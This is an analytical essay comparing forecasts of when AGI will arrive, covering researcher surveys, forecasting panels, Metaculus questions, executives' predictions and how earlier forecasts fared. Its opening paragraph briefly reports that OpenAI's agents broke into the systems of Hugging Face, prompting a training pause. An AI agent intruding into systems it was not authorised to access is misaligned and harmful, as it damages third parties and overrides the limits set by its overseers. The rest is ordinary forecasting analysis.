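All these dates depend on developers continuing to build more capable models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its newest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, after another incident, it said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

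Two weeks is about a ninth of a four-month doubling, much too short to show up in any of these trends. A long pause across the industry would show up, and Lifland and colleagues explicitly make their forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance of such a slowdown. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out, the overall chance is 35%.

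Pauses can also distort the trend. If a company delays a release but keeps using the model internally, public measurements will show a slowdown that hasn't happened inside the company.

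## Dates from surveys, forecasting platforms and company leaders

Many of the best-known dates for AGI come from asking people when they expect it, rather than from extrapolating a trend. Their answers can reflect things that a trend leaves out, such as unpublished results or a suspicion that investors will lose patience. But nobody can see how they weighed these things, whereas anyone who extrapolates a trend has to pick a curve and a threshold that others can criticise. Small changes to the question can also move the answer by decades.

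### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical tasks. AI Impacts separately asks when machines could take over every occupation.

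| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published in six venues. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) points out that the forecast dates assume nothing seriously disrupts science. They therefore leave out the chance of a war or a long pause.

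AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2042 date therefore comes from respondents who had seen at most the first reasoning models and none of the agents of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and removed people it had invited by mistake.

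Half of the respondents name the years by which the chance of the milestone will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages everyone's probabilities for each year (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, and it may not match anyone's own forecast. For example, if one person gives a 90% chance by 2042 and another gives 10%, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2042.

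Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that they depended heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents asked to name the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 2043, 20 years ahead. Those asked for the probability within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years, or 2063.

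His own summary pools the questions about tasks and occupations and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is very unsure that the median is the better choice, and cares more about showing how much people disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

### All tasks and all occupations

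The occupations question is about when it will be possible to build machines that do any occupation better than people and at lower cost. In the latest survey, the occupations date is 56 years later than the tasks date. It should be the same or earlier, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But respondents were asked only whether such machines could be built, not whether they would be deployed. They may have pictured the real labour market anyway. Or they may have thought of difficulties when asked about a specific job, such as nursing, that didn't occur to them when asked about "every task". According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why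 the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and wording contribute to it.

Whatever the cause, people with a settled view of when AI will overtake them would not move it by half a century because of a change in wording. Adamczewski also found that respondents were sharply divided on occupations, with one large group putting the chance of full automation by 2100 near zero and another putting it near one. With the usual averaging, the chance doesn't reach 80% until 2843. He also found that the tasks date has received far more coverage than the occupations date, so readers have mostly seen the earlier of two contradictory answers.

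AI Impacts repeats nearly identical questions, so the changes between its surveys are better evidence than the dates. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, and the gap between them shrank from 105 years to 56. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts says experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

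A definition closer to claim 3 appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel answered in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must:

- outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it;
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

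A system that fell short in even one profession would not meet this standard. A footnote words the standard differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it would happen, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

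It would be easy to report this as "experts give a 50% chance of AGI by 2050", but 2050 is a conditional median. The overall chance by a year t is

P(AGI by t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by t, if it arrives before 2100)

For 2050, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional forecast's 50% point in 2050 and its 75% point in 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. This is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The superforecasters' median of 2047 is also conditional, so their unconditional median must be later.

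The difference can be much larger. A forecaster who gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving this century, but expects it by 2032 if it arrives at all, has no unconditional median before 2100.

The panel's views on METR's time horizons help explain why its dates are so much later than those of forecasters who extrapolate trends. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 8 hours would take about 2.4 doublings, or ten months at one doubling every four months, but the median expert expected it to take until 2030 and the median superforecaster until 2028. Many panellists evidently expected the trend to slow sharply.

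Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the spread in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half, so a single median hides much of both.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can enter a probability for each possible date and revise it later. It has two much-quoted questions about AGI, both with far more concrete criteria than the surveys. To settle the easier one, on "weakly general AI", Metaculus (2023) requires a single system that can:

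- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange text with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten such exams;
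- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The harder question drops the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction market, has the same criteria. The system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to catch it out, and who can send images and audio files as well as text;
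- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, when given suitable robot hardware;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad academic test, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Both questions therefore require some vision, and the harder one also requires hearing and manual skill. Neither requires a system to watch or generate video, though learning from video might well help with the game and the car. Neither covers office work, so an AI that passed both might still be a bad bookkeeper, and one that did all of a company's bookkeeping would fail the harder question if it couldn't assemble a model car.

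The date also depends on when somebody shows that a system meets the criteria. According to Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, the easier question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developer credibly states that it qualifies. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen decide by vote. A capable system might therefore exist for some time before anyone tests it on the required 1980s video game.

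80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes how Metaculus forecasts fell from about 50 years away to five in the space of four years. During 2025 they moved the other way. Stored copies of the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), show the change:

| Date of copy | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
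| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | – |

The March figure comes from a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, and the July figure from Metaculus's own list of questions. That list put weakly general AI in August 2028.

### Why a date can move later while models improve

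Between February and October 2025, the median date became more than three years later, although GPT-5 and several other stronger models came out during that time. A consistent forecaster should make part of this shift just because time has passed.

In February 2025 the forecast gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system would appear by October 2026. If none has appeared by then and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the new median is the date that splits the remaining 75% in half. That date is the old forecast's 62.5th percentile (25 + 37.5), about April 2034, which is four years later than the old median.

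The same method gives a rough estimate for the dates in between, if the probability in each quarter of the forecast is spread evenly over time. By the end of October 2025, the passing of time alone would have moved the median from April 2030 to about the end of 2031. The actual Metaculus median was June 2033, so forecasters had apparently also become more pessimistic. By July 2026, time alone would have moved the median to about autumn 2033, a year later than the actual one. Overall, forecasters seem to have found the news since February 2025 mildly encouraging, even though their median had moved two and a half years later.

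Forecasters may also move their dates later when models improve less than they expected. Someone who expected an AI to be running whole projects by late 2025 would have chosen a later date after seeing one that managed only a few hours of work. The AI Futures Project's headline date was similarly late in December 2025, but the project moved it earlier again in 2026.

The group of forecasters also changes. Metaculus had 1,741 forecasters on the harder question in August 2025, up from 1,499 in February, and the newcomers may have been more sceptical. The harder question's date also depends on whichever test is passed last. Once models can pass the academic and programming tests, further progress on those doesn't bring the date forward, and the median mostly reflects what forecasters think about robots.

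### Doubts about scaling

The most quoted evidence against early dates is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran for its report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

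The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents this as a finding about language models, but the wording "current AI approaches" would also include video generators and world models. The result is therefore as much evidence against reaching AGI by scaling up video models as by scaling up text models. It isn't evidence for LeCun's view that vision is the missing ingredient.

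The question also doesn't ask for a date. Suppose a researcher gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2035 and, if scaling isn't enough, a 40% chance that somebody will find the missing idea in time. Her overall chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, so she would be among the 76% and still think AGI more likely than not by 2035. What counts as scaling is also hard to define. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning was arguably a new approach in 2024, but by 2026 developers were scaling it like any other.

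Some researchers think both that AGI is near and that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. These groups make up 66% of respondents, while 52.4% of all respondents said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The two shares add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of this small sample, or about 19 people, must have given both answers. Any of them who said that AGI already existed presumably misread one of the questions.

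### What company leaders and sceptics expect

Company leaders mostly give earlier dates than the surveys, but they are often forecasting different things.

| Person | Statement | What the statement is about |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024: as early as 2026. January 2026: possibly one or two years away | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work through text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard |
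| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024: possibly within "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025: by March 2028 | An automated AI researcher |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra may mark the start of the AGI era | No definition reported |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025: five to ten years | A system with all the cognitive abilities people have |
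| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024: probably 2025, or within two years. January 2026: 2026 or 2027 | AI smarter than the smartest person |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025: about a decade | AI that does any economically valuable task at least as well as people |
| Gary Marcus | May 2022: not by 2029 | AI that passes at least three of his five tests |

Of these, Amodei's "powerful AI", from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, is closest to claim 3, because he describes a system that can do whatever a remote worker could. It would be much more capable than the median office worker, though, so AI could take over a lot of office work before it arrived. In both essays he said it could also take much longer.

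Altman's two statements refer to different things. A few thousand days from September 2024 could mean 2030 (2,000 days) or the end of 2032 (3,000 days). The 2028 date is OpenAI's target for one job, AI research, and the company still held to it in September 2026. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires every cognitive ability, which fits his view that scaling language models won't be enough. Musk kept the same definition between 2024 and 2026 but moved his date later.

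In an interview with Patel, Karpathy said he uses the definition of AGI that people at OpenAI originally used. It includes manual work, which he noted many people now leave out. His forecast of a decade is therefore longer than Amodei's year or two partly because it also depends on robots. But Karpathy's complaints about memory and computer use apply to office work too, so the two also disagree about the technology.

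Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, offered Musk a $100,000 bet after Musk said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029. In Marcus's five tests, an AI must explain what is going on in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of working code from a description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI passed three of them. Marcus doesn't expect that by 2029, but the bet doesn't include a date by which he does.

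Brockman and Marcus have since disagreed about an existing system. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman suggested it might start the AGI era, according to a *Bloomberg* report on Insider.gr. Marcus disputed that it was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*. Better forecasting couldn't have settled the disagreement, because they don't agree on what would count as AGI.

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates how long it would then take for AI to do half of those jobs, with a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. So if AGI arrived in 2034, his median date, he would give even odds that AI was doing half of those jobs by 2044. Many apparent disagreements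 between technologists and economists are probably about this delay.

### Who answers and what they have to gain

The date depends on who answers the survey. AI Impacts thinks its latest survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. The 2023 survey may also have given a somewhat later date than a perfectly representative sample would have. AI Impacts found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner.

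Other surveys have leaned the opposite way. Of the 170 people in an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). People who choose to work on general intelligence are more likely to think it achievable. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences and found that those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them.

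Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. This might be because company researchers can see unreleased models, or because people who believe in rapid progress apply for those jobs. Both explanations are probably true, but the interviews can't show how much each contributes.

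Company leaders also have a financial interest in predicting AGI within a few years, because the promise helps them raise money and recruit staff. For OpenAI, declaring AGI also had contractual consequences. Under the agreement it announced with Microsoft in October 2025, an expert panel had to verify any declaration that it had reached AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights lasted until the panel did so. Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown suggests that the early dates are not only a sales pitch, though warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Sceptics have reputations at stake as well. Marcus has criticised deep learning for many years, and conceding that it had led to AGI would damage his credibility.

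Having many forecasters protects against error less than it seems to, because they draw on the same information, such as the METR chart and product launches. The page for Metaculus's easier question quotes surveys of AI researchers before asking visitors for a date, so any agreement between the Metaculus median and those surveys is partly due to the surveys' influence on forecasters.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of

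n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. Metaculus had about 1,900 forecasters on the harder question in July 2026. If r were 0.3, a number chosen only for illustration, they would be worth 1,900 / 570.7, or a little over three independent forecasters. Another thousand people reading the same chart would add almost nothing, while a few with different evidence, such as managers who had tried to hand a whole department's work to agents, could add a good deal.

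## How earlier forecasts turned out

Adding more forecasters does little to improve a forecast if they share the same mistake, so it helps to check forecasts whose dates have passed. Most of these were about pictures, mathematics, code or money, and few were about AGI itself. The ones about pictures and video test claim 1 most directly.

### Video from a new angle

In its surveys, AI Impacts also asks researchers when AI will reach smaller milestones, including one for video. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a system that takes a short video of a scene and builds a 3D model good enough to produce a realistic video from a substantially different angle. For example, it could turn a video of a walk through a house into one that follows a very different path. In 2023, researchers thought this would more likely than not be feasible by 2033.

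AI has probably passed this milestone already. Neural radiance fields (2020) and Gaussian splatting (2023) turn photographs or video frames into a 3D model that software can render from new viewpoints. Parts of the scene that weren't filmed, such as the back of a sofa, are the hard part. But the video only has to be realistic, not accurate, so a system could invent them.

AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be reached without anyone demonstrating it, which makes it hard to show that a forecast put the milestone too late.

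The milestone is also weaker evidence for claim 1 than it sounds, because radiance fields and splatting owe little to the method behind language models. They usually fit a separate model to each scene, using the geometry of the camera's positions. The researchers were asked when the task would be feasible, not which method would achieve it.

### The image-generator bet

A better test of claim 1 is a $100 bet that Scott Alexander made with a commenter called Vitor in June 2022, soon after DALL-E 2 came out. DALL-E 2 could draw the things in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would fix most of this, while Vitor thought fixing it would take a real internal model of the world.

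Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. The best image generator of June 2025 would make ten pictures for each of five prompts, including the fox, a raven with a key in its mouth and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
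| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| Late 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to another tester |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander first claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff check the pictures. The staff accepted only the picture of a cat in a top hat. In the rejected pictures, the bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe, and a basketball that was supposed to be red was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew the claim.

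Other forecasters were also too early. Metaculus's *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, and Alexander cites prediction markets at 62%. When Surge AI repeated the test in January 2024, DALL-E 3 was one prompt short of passing.

Even careful people disagreed about the scores. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, failing only the raven. Alexander, judging a similar set of pictures, also failed the fox because it had no lipstick. In June 2025 GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt, and the bet's judge, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, agreed that Alexander had won.

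The terms were lenient, because allowing ten tries per prompt raises a weak image generator's score, just as it raised Veo 3's score on mazes. If the tries are independent, a model that got any given picture right only 15% of the time would have about a 94% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the terms but denied that compositionality, the problem of building or understanding a whole from its parts, had been solved. He had a point, since GPT-4o made mistakes when Alexander himself gave it a harder prompt, for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. In another test, which Marcus described in *Image generation*, Google's Imagen 4 failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut.

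By April 2026 Willison was showing a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Several failures that critics thought were fundamental have lasted only a few years, though this is only one picture and there will always be a harder prompt.

Both sides of the bet were partly right about the cause. Alexander had expected the problems to go away after "a few months of future research", but by a strict judge's standard they took more than two years. Vitor had said that image generators were missing something basic, and by 2025 ChatGPT's generator had moved from diffusion to the GPT architecture. If that counts as a new approach, he deserves some credit, although Imagen 3 had come close to winning the bet, or already won it, with diffusion.

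### Full-length films

Forecasts of AI films have been less precisely worded. In April 2023 the director Joe Russo said AI would be able to create a film within two years. He imagined a viewer asking for a 90-minute romantic comedy starring themselves and Marilyn Monroe. No public system could do that in April 2025.

Alexander wrote a question for Manifold on whether an AI will be able, in early 2028, to make a full, high-quality film from a prompt, roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production. The question is still open.

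The video generators in the 2026 tests produced clips of up to ten seconds, and a two-hour film would need 720 clips of that length. If each clip had an independent 99% chance of fitting the rest of the story, the chance that all 720 fitted would be 0.99^720, or about 0.07%. A system that could check its clips and redo the bad ones would do far better, but the checking is currently unreliable too.

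People can already assemble a long film from AI clips by writing the script, picking the best takes and cutting out the mistakes. An "AI film" made this way would still affect a studio's budget, but it is weak evidence of whether a generator could make one on its own.

### Todd's score for 18 months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the broadest recent scoring of AI forecasts. It compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and Todd himself with what happened over about 18 months.

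| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

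Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still much too low. He says superforecasters were among those who predicted the slowest progress, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

That rule multiplies a leader's timescale by one to three. Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that powerful AI might be one or two years away, so the rule gives a date between early 2027 and early 2032. However, nobody has tested the rule over a period nearly that long.

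Todd writes, slightly inaccurately, that most people expected an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 and that a model reached it in April. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that opened on 20 April, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of about 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, which is above the public's median but just below the other two. Todd's broader point still holds, because the forecasters had expected that much progress to take the rest of the year.

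Mathematics surprised people most. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in 2050, and those in the December 2024 survey expected it in about 2054. Todd reports that an AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful with a million-dollar reward, in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof, and that could take years.

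Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the end of 2026, which he thinks may be too high.

Todd is assessing his own forecasts, and he chose which ones to include. He also wrote the 80,000 Hours article that argued for a real chance of AGI by 2030, so evidence of fast progress supports his case. But he reports his worst misses too. He made five formal forecasts; three outcomes fell within the range he gave, and the other two were far above it.

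He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older trend. He also thought of benchmark scores in percentage points. When a score keeps doubling, going from 10% to 20% takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%, and someone who adds two points each time will be badly late. (The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%.)

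Forecasts for 2025 alone look less one-sided. In a survey cited by AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), respondents expected AI to score 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found that some forecasts were too high, and argued that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much as a result. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress therefore depends a good deal on including 2026 and on the choice of benchmarks.

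### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. When its authors graded it in early 2026, they compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario, because a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. By that measure, actual progress was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

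The AI Futures Project averaged over categories of prediction and put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with a range of 58–66% depending on the average used. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than measures of what AI can do.

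They then lengthened the rest of the scenario's timeline. The start of 2027 is about 1.75 years after April 2025, and the end is about 2.7 years after. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 2.7 and 4.2 years, which moves the scenario's takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Some of the grades depend on awkward choices, such as which version of a forecast to grade. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their originally published curve, which contained an error. Their estimate of how much AI speeds up research fell behind the forecast mostly because their starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project explains in a comment that METR's trial, in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, hadn't come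 out when it wrote the scenario.

Revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario, according to a reply from the graders on the newsletter Second Thoughts. Todd notes that *AI 2027* had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. He also cites the authors' later estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the story.

The scenario's next big forecast will probably be less accurate. At the scenario's speed, the 80% horizon would reach about three working weeks (around 120 hours) by the end of 2026. That is 5.3 doublings from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, which would require a doubling about every seven weeks since April. METR may not be able to measure a horizon that long.

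It also isn't obvious whose forecast the authors were grading. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Todd describes the scenario as the single most likely course of events, which can come earlier than the median. If a forecaster thought 2027 the most likely year but had a later median, events could run behind the scenario without the forecast being wrong.

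Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before *AI 2027*. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of the next five years in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that he got everything right, then lists exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

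Two of those three errors were on the side of caution. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, since he helped write *AI 2027*. People also remember the 2021 essay because it succeeded, which creates a selection problem. If 50 people had written similar essays and one had done well by luck, readers would now hear about that one. Luck alone seems unlikely to explain so many specific correct predictions, but nobody has compared the essay with a fair sample of others from the time.

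### AGI dates that came and went

Forecasts of AGI itself have a much worse record. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own project would have AGI by the end of 2025, but it did not. He defined AGI as proving theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could.

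AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts. Only one came true, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Musk's claim, Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true.

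Inaccurate forecasts of human-level AI are much older than language models. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

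Forecasts are not useful if the predicted date always stays 20 years away. The recent surveys don't follow this pattern, because the gap has shrunk. Portfolio reports that the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing everything better than humans was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in the latest survey. But 18 years is also within Armstrong and Sotala's range. If the next few surveys still put the date 18 years away, that would suggest the surveys follow the pattern after all.

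Sceptics have also been wrong. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted AI's recent progress in mathematics, and Todd notes that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Forecasters on Metaculus give a 97% chance that AI will pass at least three of Marcus's five tests before 2030, which Marcus doesn't expect.

### From benchmark forecasts to AGI dates

If forecasters expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, that is a reason to move their AGI dates somewhat earlier. How much earlier depends on how closely benchmark performance is related to AGI.

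A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on the speed of progress and the distance left to go. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is 12 steps away and expects 2 steps a year, so she predicts it in 6 years. If progress turns out to be 3 steps a year, she should predict 4 years instead. But if she doesn't know whether 6 steps remain or 60, then at 3 steps a year AGI is between 2 and 20 years away, and knowing the speed does little to narrow that range.

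Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But a forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still give a late date if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress elsewhere. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Because they don't disagree about the benchmarks themselves, the benchmark results of the past 18 months can't show which of them is right.

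Some evidence supports the doubters. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would also improve AI at messier work where answers are hard to check. The benefits of training models to follow instructions had carried over to other tasks, but during 2025 it became clear that those of the new reasoning training weren't carrying over nearly as well. Of Todd's measures, the two that beat expectations by the most were tests with checkable answers.

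Revenue shows that customers find AI useful for something, which benchmark scores alone don't show. But a company might pay a lot for coding agents without trusting them with anything else.

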